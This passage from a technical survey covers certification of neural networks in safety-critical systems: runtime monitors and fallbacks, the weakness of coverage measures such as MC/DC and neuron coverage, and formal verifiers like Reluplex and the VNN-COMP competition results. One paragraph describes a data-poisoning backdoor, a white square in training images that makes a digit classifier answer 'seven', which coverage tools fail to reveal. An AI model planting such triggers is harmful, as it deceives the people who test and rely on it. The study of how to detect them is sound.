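The best reply is that the monitor can have an easier task than the network. A radar may be unable to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost, but it can detect a solid object within stopping distance, and that may be enough to decide when to brake. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list several measures of this kind, including pairing a learned component with a conventional checker and comparing the learned component's output with maps and position data. They think such measures are necessary for most safety-critical uses, because a learned component alone reaches only a low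 integrity level.

How much this helps depends on the task. It works well for large solid objects on a railway line, where almost anything in the way is a reason to brake, but less well for a red signal or a "no entry" sign, because radar cannot detect its meaning.

### When the fallback is dangerous or costly

A cautious monitor can cause harm as well as delay. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. Even for trains, Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals.

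Engineers can design a better fallback than stopping. The train's kernel has a degraded mode in which the train continues at a lower speed, and the Air Force work on Simplex allowed for several recovery actions. The in-flight checks that Mehmood and colleagues use would keep an aircraft on a path already found to be safe. But each of these fallbacks needs its own evidence, and if a fallback has to recognise its surroundings to choose a safe path, the perception problem remains.

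False alarms also make a system less useful. In the freight-train design, a single channel can stop the train by reporting an obstacle that isn't there. If each of the six channels did so independently once in a million images, and processed ten images a second, the train would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every five hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would eventually let the train follow any two modules that agree. With their other assumptions unchanged, this would meet the safety target if each channel missed 2 per cent of obstacles instead of 4.

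The original Simplex design makes false alarms more disruptive because the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that can return control to the network and that retrains the network during operation to make it safer. Control can be returned to a frozen network, but retraining in service changes the network and would take the system outside the scope of the draft aviation standard.

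How much guarding a network needs also depends on the safety target, and railway engineers have not agreed on one. Thomas and Conrad report that a German research project, safe.trAIn, accepts a perception system that fails on 1 per cent of the occasions when it is needed. With two obstacles a day, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, over 8,000 times the rate that Peleska and colleagues allow. A single two-channel module would easily meet the 1 per cent target if its channels fail independently. Human drivers are also difficult to use as a benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite research finding that drivers have little chance of spotting an obstacle and reacting in time, and can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility.

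## Can a coverage measure show that a network has been tested enough?

Testers of ordinary software use structural coverage as a target. At level A, their tests must show that every condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision (MC/DC). Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, argued that this target fails for neural networks, for reasons that depend on the neuron function. With a smooth function such as the inverse tangent, the code has no branches, so a single test satisfies MC/DC. With the ReLU, every neuron contains an if-then-else, and the number of possible branchings grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so they considered MC/DC almost intractable.

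They are right about smooth functions, but on the ReLU they confuse MC/DC with a much stronger measure. A ReLU contains one decision, whether the sum is greater than zero, and that decision has one condition. MC/DC requires only that such a decision be true in one test and false in another, so each neuron must be on at least once and off at least once. The first test puts every neuron in one of these states, and the tester then needs at most one more test per neuron to cover the other. A network of 3,000 neurons therefore needs at most 3,001 tests, and usually far fewer, because one new input switches many neurons.

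The exponential count comes from path coverage, which requires a test for every possible route through a program. In the network, each route is a possible combination of on and off neurons, so 3,000 neurons could require as many as 2³⁰⁰⁰ tests, a number with 904 digits. DO-178C does not require path coverage at any level.

A neuron with a large positive bias might be on for every realistic image, and the tester may not know whether to keep looking for an input that turns it off. Testers of conventional software have the same problem with conditions that no real input can change.

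### Full coverage of a small network

Even the requirement to see every neuron on and off assumes that the code has a separate branch for each one. Programmers normally write a single branch inside a loop. Suppose a cargo hold has two temperature sensors, and a tiny network reports by how many degrees their readings, *a* and *b*, differ:

```
for i = 1 to 2
    sum = w[i][1]*a + w[i][2]*b
    if sum > 0
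        h[i] = sum
    else
        h[i] = 0
output = h[1] + h[2]
```

The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. For readings of 3 and 1, the sums are 2 and −2, so the program takes the upper branch on its first pass through the loop and the lower branch on its second. The output is 2, which is correct. This one test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC.

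Now suppose the second neuron's weights are wrongly set to −1 and 0. The same test gives sums of 2 and −3, so the output is still 2 and coverage is still complete. But for readings of 1 and 3, the faulty network returns 0 instead of 2. The coverage tool cannot reveal this because it measures only the code, and the fault is in the table of weights. With other weights, both neurons might be on in the first test, and the tester would need a second test to complete the coverage. If the programmer calls a library function for "max", the program has no branch of its own to cover.

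Tracking each neuron separately would help. The faulty second neuron turns on only when the first reading is below zero, so the tester would have to add a test with readings such as −1 and 1. The network returns 1 instead of 2 for that test, which exposes the fault. But readings of −2 and 0 would also turn the neuron on, and the faulty network happens to give the right answer for those.

MC/DC is therefore mostly easy to achieve on a network's code, but engineers learn almost nothing about the network by achieving it. Cheng and colleagues recommend replacing it with formal analysis of safety properties. After the correction, there is still a case for replacing it, but the reason is now this lack of information rather than the one they gave.

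### How many patterns a layer can produce

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compare measures based on such patterns to path coverage. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but covering all the patterns of a small network is more feasible than this growth suggests.

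Take a single layer of 50 ReLUs. In principle they have 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If the layer receives only one number, though, each neuron switches at one point on a line, and 50 points cut a line into at most 51 pieces. Each piece has one pattern. If the layer receives two numbers, each neuron switches along a straight line in a plane, and 50 lines cut the plane into at most 1,276 pieces. In general, for *n* neurons and *d* inputs,

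number of patterns ≤ C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* neurons out of *n*. Fifty neurons with five inputs have at most 2,369,936 patterns. At a hundred tests a second, a tester who already had an input for each pattern could run them all in under seven hours. MC/DC on the same 50 neurons needs at most 51 tests.

This reduction disappears for images. A greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 inputs, far more than the layer has neurons, so the formula allows all 2⁵⁰ patterns. Testing them all at the same speed would take over 350,000 years, and further layers can add more patterns. Even a correct answer for every pattern would not prove the network correct. While the pattern stays the same, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, but the right answer may vary in a more complicated way.

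### Measures designed for networks

Because covering the code says so little, researchers began to measure the neurons. DeepXplore, a testing tool published in 2017, introduced neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test ÷ all neurons

The tester chooses the threshold *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of this choice with a six-neuron network, after scaling each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1. Coverage is 67 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent at 0.75.

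Researchers usually present neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Some test must activate each neuron, but no test has to leave it inactive, so with a threshold of 0 neuron coverage is weaker than MC/DC applied to each ReLU. It can also be very easy to achieve. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) needed only two test images to reach 100 per cent on LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and they found many more errors after that.

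DeepGauge, a set of measures from 2018, divides each neuron's behaviour more finely. In the table, "low" and "high" are a neuron's smallest and largest outputs on the training images.

| Measure | How testers calculate it |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Divide each neuron's range from low to high into *k* equal sections; sections reached ÷ (*k* × number of neurons) |
| Boundary coverage | (Neurons driven above high + neurons driven below low) ÷ (2 × number of neurons) |
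| Strong activation coverage | Neurons driven above high ÷ number of neurons |
| Top-*k* coverage | Neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer in at least one test ÷ number of neurons |
| Top-*k* patterns | The number of different combinations of most active neurons, counted across all layers |

For example, if a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 5 in training and *k* is 10, the tests must produce an output between 0 and 0.5, another between 0.5 and 1, and so on.

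Surprise adequacy compares the activity of many neurons at once on a test input with their activity on the training images. One version divides the distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest image of any other class. A value above 1 means that the neurons' activity on the input is more like their activity on another class. To measure coverage, testers divide the range of values into intervals and count how many their tests reach.

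Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC itself in 2019. They treat a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. A pair of tests covers the two neurons if both of them change between the tests while every other neuron in the first layer stays unchanged:

change(*i*) and change(*j*) and no change in any other neuron of *i*'s layer

A change can be either a change of sign, meaning that the neuron switches on or off, or a sufficient change of value. This gives four measures, each named with the condition's change first: sign-sign, sign-value, value-sign and value-value.

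In the correct version of the sensor network, readings of 3 and 1 followed by 2 and 2 form a sign-sign pair, because the first neuron switches off, the second stays off, and the output falls from 2 to 0. Readings of 1 and 3 followed by 2 and 2 do the same for the second neuron, so three tests give full coverage. Two layers of a thousand neurons contain a million combinations of one neuron from each layer. For each combination, the tester has to find two inputs that switch one neuron without switching the other 999 in its layer.

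The resemblance to the original MC/DC is mostly mathematical. In the cargo-fire program, a tester isolates the smoke signal because a requirement specifies what effect it should have. No requirement specifies that a given neuron should affect another in the next layer, so a tester can't check whether that effect should exist, only whether the network's final answer is right.

### Different scores for the same tests

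Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) built DNNCov, a tool that calculates many of these measures together, and described it in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. They applied it to ResNet20, an image classifier, using the 10,000 standard test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

| Measure | Coverage of ResNet20 |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% |
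| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 99.16% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 13.99% |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 10 | 98.75% |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 1,000 | 71.16% |
| Boundary coverage | 5.55% |
| Strong activation coverage | 6.46% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 24.66% |
| MC/DC, sign-value | 51.58% |
| MC/DC, value-sign | 52.20% |
| MC/DC, value-value | 99.63% |

To keep the MC/DC calculations manageable, Usman and colleagues counted whole feature maps instead of single neurons. A feature map is a group of neurons that detect the same visual feature in different parts of an image.

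An assessor could not tell from these figures whether 10,000 images are enough. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces neuron coverage from nearly complete to 14 per cent, and neither the network nor its requirements determine which threshold is right. Boundary coverage is low because the test images resemble the training images. EASA wants test data to represent conditions in service, so a developer who follows its guidance could get low boundary coverage.

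ResNet20 classified only 68.7 per cent of the test images correctly, even though the tests achieved complete neuron coverage. This shows that the coverage percentage does not measure the quality of the network. The result does not count against neuron coverage as a measure of tests, since these tests did find the errors.

In another experiment, the team checked whether each measure could distinguish a varied test set from a narrow one. They assembled sets of 800 images of handwritten digits, with the narrowest set showing only one digit and the most varied showing all ten. Eleven of the 14 measures and settings scored highest on the set with all ten, though a tester could have spotted the missing digits by reading the labels. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100 per cent even when every image showed the same digit, while sign-sign and sign-value coverage were zero for every set.

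The tool also measured TinyTaxiNet, a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway. Its 7,386 simulated test images turned on only 67.65 per cent of the neurons. Usman and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the images may not have tested the network enough, but they recognise that developers may instead be able to delete the neurons that stayed off.

### Whether higher coverage goes with finding more errors

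A coverage measure could still be useful as a rough predictor. If test sets with higher coverage usually expose more errors, a tester has a reason to prefer them even without knowing what each neuron does. Early work on DeepXplore and DeepGauge supported this idea. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the errors probably came from the search for adversarial (slightly altered) images and had little to do with high coverage.

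Harel-Canada and colleagues studied neuron coverage using 2,095 test sets and eight networks, including two that steer a car. They made each set by altering 100 ordinary images with one of two standard methods for producing adversarial images. To each method they added a term that rewards more evenly spread neuron activity, which tends to raise neuron coverage. They then measured the correlation between coverage and the share of altered images that fooled the network. Of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two methods and four coverage thresholds, two showed a strong positive correlation and 33 a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

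The design exaggerates the case against coverage, because the added term gives the algorithm a second goal, which can be expected to make it worse at finding errors. The altered images fooled the network 65 per cent of the time on average without the term, and only 35 per cent with the term at its greatest strength. The result is good evidence that maximising neuron coverage is a poor way to generate tests. It is weaker evidence about test sets that people collect by other means, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless.

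Yan and colleagues tried to improve eight networks the way programmers improve software, by testing it and fixing the bugs. In each of ten rounds, they added 250 adversarial images to the training data, choosing the images that would raise coverage the most. They then retrained the network and measured its robustness in 11 ways. Coverage rose, but none of the robustness measures improved steadily. Across all the networks, the correlations between coverage and robustness were mostly weak, and some were negative.

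Their most damaging finding was that an attack still fooled the networks almost every time when they limited how much each adversarial image could change the coverage. So even when a test set has very high coverage, a tester can easily find errors that add almost nothing to that coverage. They also found that the number of top-*k* patterns rose almost in proportion to the number of images, whether the images were adversarial or ordinary, so that measure was little more than a count of the tests.

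Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 networks (25 originals and 75 that they had retrained on adversarial images). Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively, between −0.16 and −0.29, with a score that estimates how large a change to an image the network can withstand. But they used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so the result compares networks and is little evidence of which tests are better. A network whose neurons activate easily will have high coverage with almost any images.

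The same study also found that when adversarial images raised coverage, the size of the rise did not predict how much more robust the network became after retraining. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because a programmer who fixes a bug corrects a known mistake, whereas retraining can produce a rather different network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated Yan and colleagues' comparison of two ways of generating adversarial images. Methods guided by coverage were again less effective, both at finding errors and at making networks more robust, than methods that calculate directly which small changes will mislead the network.

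These studies mostly treat adversarial images as the faults to find. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that research on neural coverage has paid little or no attention to errors on ordinary inputs. The developers of a cargo-fire detector would worry more about a dusty lens than about someone tampering with pixels. There is strong evidence that coverage has no useful link with adversarial robustness, but its link with ordinary errors remains largely untested. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

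### A score that can fall when testers add tests

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called NLC that needs no thresholds. It looks at how widely the outputs of neurons vary across the tests, and at how they vary together. For a layer of *m* neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1 ÷ *m*²) × Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|, summed over all *i* and *j*

where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, or the variance if *i* and *j* are the same neuron. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. In experiments by its developers, NLC did better than earlier measures.

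Kim and colleagues show that NLC lacks a basic property of coverage, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

To keep the score from falling, NLC ignores any test that would lower it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come before tests with outputs of 10 and −10, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. In the reverse order, it starts at 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of several networks. For VGG16, a large image classifier, the lowest score was 10.42 per cent below the highest. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, the differences ranged from 0.84 to 4.22 per cent.

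An assessor who repeated the calculation with the same images could therefore get a different result than the developer did. NLC also has no maximum, so no score can show that testing is complete. In every network the team examined, the last layer supplied over 89 per cent of the total, so the other layers had little influence on it.

Scores don't fall when a measure uses fixed thresholds, because a neuron that one test has covered stays covered. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and the figures for ResNet20 show how much can depend on that choice. Kim and colleagues think a measure without thresholds might still be possible, perhaps based on the volume of the space that the neurons' outputs fill, but it could take a lot of computation and would not give testers a simple percentage.

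### Coverage in ordinary programs

A defender of neural coverage can reply that coverage is a weak predictor of faults in ordinary programs too, yet DO-178C requires it. Researchers disagree about the evidence on ordinary programs. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a study by Inozemtseva and colleagues that found a lack of correlation between code coverage and defect detection, but Yan and colleagues cite ten earlier works and regard the link as well established. Such results are hard to interpret partly because a larger test set tends both to reach more code and to find more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage contributes little. Kim and colleagues add that no theory guarantees that satisfying a stricter measure will reveal more faults, and they consider the experiments inconclusive.

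The reply works against a critic whose only objection to neural coverage is that its correlations are weak. But certification uses coverage to find code that is not needed to meet any requirement, such as the maintenance flag in the cargo-fire program. This use does not depend on a correlation, because engineers investigate even a single untested branch.

An experiment by Usman and colleagues comes close to testing whether neural measures can do the same. They added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, to train the network to answer "seven" whenever the square appeared. The trained network classified 98.63 per cent of normal test images correctly, but only 10.38 per cent of images with the square. Like the maintenance flag, the square triggers behaviour that nobody required, and the testers do not know about it.

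On 1,000 normal images, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 and value-value MC/DC both reached 100 per cent, so a tester who relied on either would have found no gap to investigate. Sign-sign MC/DC was zero with or without images containing the square, so everything counted as untested and a tester could not have used it to decide where to look. Boundary coverage and four related scores rose when the team added images with the square, but a tester who has those images already knows about the problem.

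The failure comes from a structural difference between programs and networks. In an ordinary program, an extra function usually has its own lines of code, which don't run until something triggers them. Usman and colleagues observe that almost every test of a network exercises almost every neuron, and that the network's behaviour depends on the neurons' values. The neurons that respond to the white square can also help to read normal digits. Finer measures leave gaps, but too many to investigate. With a thousand sections per neuron, the tests of ResNet20 missed 29 per cent of the sections, and no requirement specifies which sections should ever occur.

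Coverage is more useful when it counts things that people have specified. The runway sign developers' chart of how many images meet each data requirement is one example. Input distribution coverage, proposed in 2023, is an attempt to automate this for images that are not labeled by requirement. A separate network reduces each image to a small set of features, and the tool counts the combinations of features that the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But the features come from existing images, so the tool cannot report a condition that none of those images shows.

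## Can static analysis and formal proof do what testing cannot?

A test checks one input, and coverage measures give little help in deciding how many tests a neural network needs. Static analysis and formal proof can cover every input in a set at once. The short program that does the network's arithmetic is easy to analyse, but the function it computes from the table of weights is much harder, partly because it is difficult to decide what to prove about it.

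### The code of a frozen network

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers and noted that a frozen network can be verified statically because it is deterministic. A network that keeps learning in service needs checking while it runs.

The three-loop program is close to ideal for a static analyser. The layout of the layers fixes how many times each loop runs, so a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons does a million multiplications whatever the image contains. The program also needs no memory beyond arrays of known size. An analyser can so confirm that the program never reads past the end of an array, and can estimate its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to finish.

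*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes work on ACETONE. This tool automatically turns a frozen feedforward network, in which data flow only from input to output, into plain C code meant for certification. The code carries out the operations in the network's description, and its outputs match those of the training software to within numerical error. A separate analyser, OTAWA, estimates the code's worst-case execution time.

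One processor core may be too slow for a larger network, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to several cores. The tool treats each layer as a task and assigns it a core and a start time in advance. In LeNet-5, a small image classifier, each layer has to wait for the one before, so extra cores don't help until an engineer splits the first layers into parallel branches. Cores that share a memory can also delay one another. The study doesn't model this interference and instead adds a margin to every time estimate, so the timing evidence holds only if the margin is large enough to cover the delays.

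Ordinary program verifiers do much worse when they have to reason about the numbers the code computes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of them on 912 tasks. CBMC got the most right, 375 in its best run, but raised 69 false alarms in that run. ESBMC made no mistakes in its best run but solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo marked 10 to 27 false properties as true, depending on the run. Researchers have therefore built specialized verifiers for neural networks.

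### How a network verifier works

A network verifier takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *D* and a property *P* of the output, and tries to settle one statement:

for every *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) has property *P*

A verifier either proves a statement about a network, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or gives up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for certification because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort.

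One exact way to check whether a network satisfies a property is to go through its activation patterns, the combinations of on and off ReLUs. As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, everything in a network except its neuron functions is linear, so within one pattern a standard algorithm can quickly determine whether any input violates the property. But a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

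The other way is to calculate bounds. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron's output must lie in. This is fast, but it loses precision. Take a tiny network with two identical neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* between 0 and 1

The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range from 0 to 1, so the difference could be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 or as high as 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but far too wide, because the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same *x*. Cutting the input range into ten pieces narrows the bounds to between −0.1 and 0.1. With five inputs, cutting each range into ten pieces would produce 100,000 boxes.

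Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. In this example *x* is never negative, so ReLU(*x*) is just *x*, and the tool gets *y* = *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the ReLU bends at zero, and the tool encloses it between two straight lines:

α*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1) ÷ 2, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper bound on *y* is then (*x* + 1) ÷ 2 − α*x*. With α = 0 this can reach 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic, but with α = ½ it is ½ everywhere. The tool tightens the bounds further by splitting the problem at *x* = 0. The ReLU is a straight line on each side, so both bounds become exactly 0.

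This combination, called branch and bound, first calculates bounds that take little computation, then splits only where they are too loose. The best tools in the latest international competition for network verifiers use it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Reluplex and the worst case

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so checking every combination would have meant up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex instead starts with trial values that may violate some ReLUs' rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough, so many ReLUs are never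 split.

The networks were 45 early prototypes for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five measurements, such as the speed and course of the two aircraft, and advises whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved properties that an engineer can state in feet and degrees, for example that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

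They also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The link is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. If three inputs are each 0 for false or 1 for true, then

1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃)

equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. Many such pieces together, with extra neurons to rule out fractional inputs, make a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

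The result concerns the worst case and doesn't mean that any particular network is hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

### The highway predictor

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues applied exact solving to neural networks for driving a car. The networks take 84 inputs about the car's speed, the vehicles around it and the road, and output suggestions for how fast to move sideways and whether to accelerate. The safety rule is that a network must never output a high leftward speed when another vehicle is on the car's left. The verifier searched for the highest average leftward speed that each network could output in that situation.

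| Network | Highest speed to the left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 10 neurons | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 layers of 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 layers of 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 layers of 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 layers of 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 layers of 60 | not found | time-out |
| 4 layers of 60 | proved never above 3 m/s | 11,060 s |

Proof times do not rise steadily with network size. The network with 25 neurons per layer took about a twentieth as long as the smaller one with 20 per layer, so an engineer can't predict from the number of neurons whether a proof will finish.

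The last two rows concern the same network. To find the exact maximum, the solver has to keep splitting the problem into cases until its upper bound meets the highest value it has found. To prove that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second, it can drop any case as soon as the upper bound for that case falls below 3. A safety requirement usually needs only a limit, so the second, easier proof is usually enough.

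Engineers still have to choose the limit. At 3 metres per second, a car crosses most of a lane in one second, so this proof would not satisfy many safety engineers. The five exact results are more useful. Cheng and colleagues had trained the networks on the same data and were surprised when the verifier showed that not all of them met the safety requirement.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

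The VNN-COMP competition has run every year since 2020 and is the best measure of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

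| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | up to 37 million | 66 of 72 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
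| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | not stated | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Reluplex and its successor took from seconds to days to check the ACAS Xu properties, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools resolved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

The largest network, VGGNet16, was not the hardest to verify. It has over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, which use a more complicated design, yet the winner settled all the VGGNet16 problems. One reason is that some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change, so few ReLUs can switch. Another problem set, ReluSplitter, contains networks rewritten so that more neurons can switch. They compute exactly the same functions as the original networks but are harder to verify.

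Verifiers can now prove some properties of networks as large as those in real products, so the doubts that Dagstuhl participants expressed in 2024 about formally modelling neural networks need qualifying. But the 94 per cent score does not predict the success rate on a product, because researchers selected the test problems, often by removing ones that were too easy or by adjusting the difficulty.

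Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. In tests of provable robustness, one network classified 83.5 per cent of small colour pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66 per cent would still be classified correctly after any change of up to two shades in each pixel. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight shades, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN still exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 5 per cent of 60,000 problems.

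### Whether the proof covers the installed network

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error, and another tool had 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

Some verifier errors could go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. But the designers of the problem set had already removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Its result may be an advance, but an assessor would need independent evidence.

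Rounding causes a more basic problem. Most verifiers reason about ideal real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that broke properties a verifier had reported as proved. Szász and colleagues went further and showed that a verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the network in service, because the order of the additions affects the result. In a common format with 53 binary digits of precision,

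(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The first sum loses the 1 because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. Szász and colleagues designed networks to exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested gave a guarantee that did not hold in use. An ordinary network would rarely be so sensitive, but a developer who buys a network from a supplier can't assume it is ordinary.

The same model can also produce different results on different chips without anyone intending it. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a comparison of the same models on five makes of chip. Agreement with the NVIDIA chip ranged from 99.8 per cent on an AMD chip to 85.9 per cent on an Apple one. Veit points out that chip makers seldom specify what each basic operation should compute, so there is no specification to show which chip is right.

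Engineers can reduce the problem by using plain sequential C code of the kind ACETONE produces, which fixes the order of the additions as long as the compiler doesn't change it. They can also prove a property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. Suppose a verifier shows that the score for "fire" always stays at least 0.01 above the score for "no fire". If a separate analysis shows that the rounding error in each score is at most 0.001, the installed network must give the same answer as the ideal one.

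### What there is to prove

For image networks, the usual property is robustness. Someone picks an image *x* that the network classifies correctly, and the verifier tries to prove that small changes will not alter the answer:

if every pixel of *x*′ is within ε of the same pixel of *x*, then class(*x*′) = class(*x*)

This property fits in one line because it doesn't describe what the image shows. A person has already supplied the right answer for *x*, and the property only requires the network to give the same answer for images close to *x*. The requirement "the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one" can't be written this way, so the earlier argument about missing specifications applies here too.

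A robustness proof can cover more images than any test programme could try, but they are only a tiny fraction of all possible images. If each pixel of a 128-by-128 greyscale image may stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3¹⁶³⁸⁴ versions of the image, a number with 7,818 digits. The number of possible images of that size has 39,457 digits. All the versions in the proof look alike to a person, and a proof about one picture of a cargo fire would not cover the same fire with the camera moved a metre to the left.

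Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes to a network's input. One problem set in the competition covers camera movements in a room. The winner settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. In a set of 60 problems about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and the controller reacts to that image. Nine tools settled all 60.

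The generator lets engineers write the property in terms of position and heading, which is an improvement. The proof then covers every image the generator can draw within the stated ranges. It does not establish that those images include everything a real camera might record, and regulators face the same question of coverage when they ask for complete data.

Networks that receive a few physical measurements avoid this difficulty. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings, with rules such as an expected output range for a given input range. The winner settled all 62 problems. Another set of problems covers safety properties of simple control systems over their entire range of states, and the winner settled all 12. Safety Nets avoid the difficulty more fully, because the original table specifies an answer for every grid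 point.

### What machine-written proofs could change

AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line, which could considerably reduce the work of verification. One sign of this is that AI can already write a good verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

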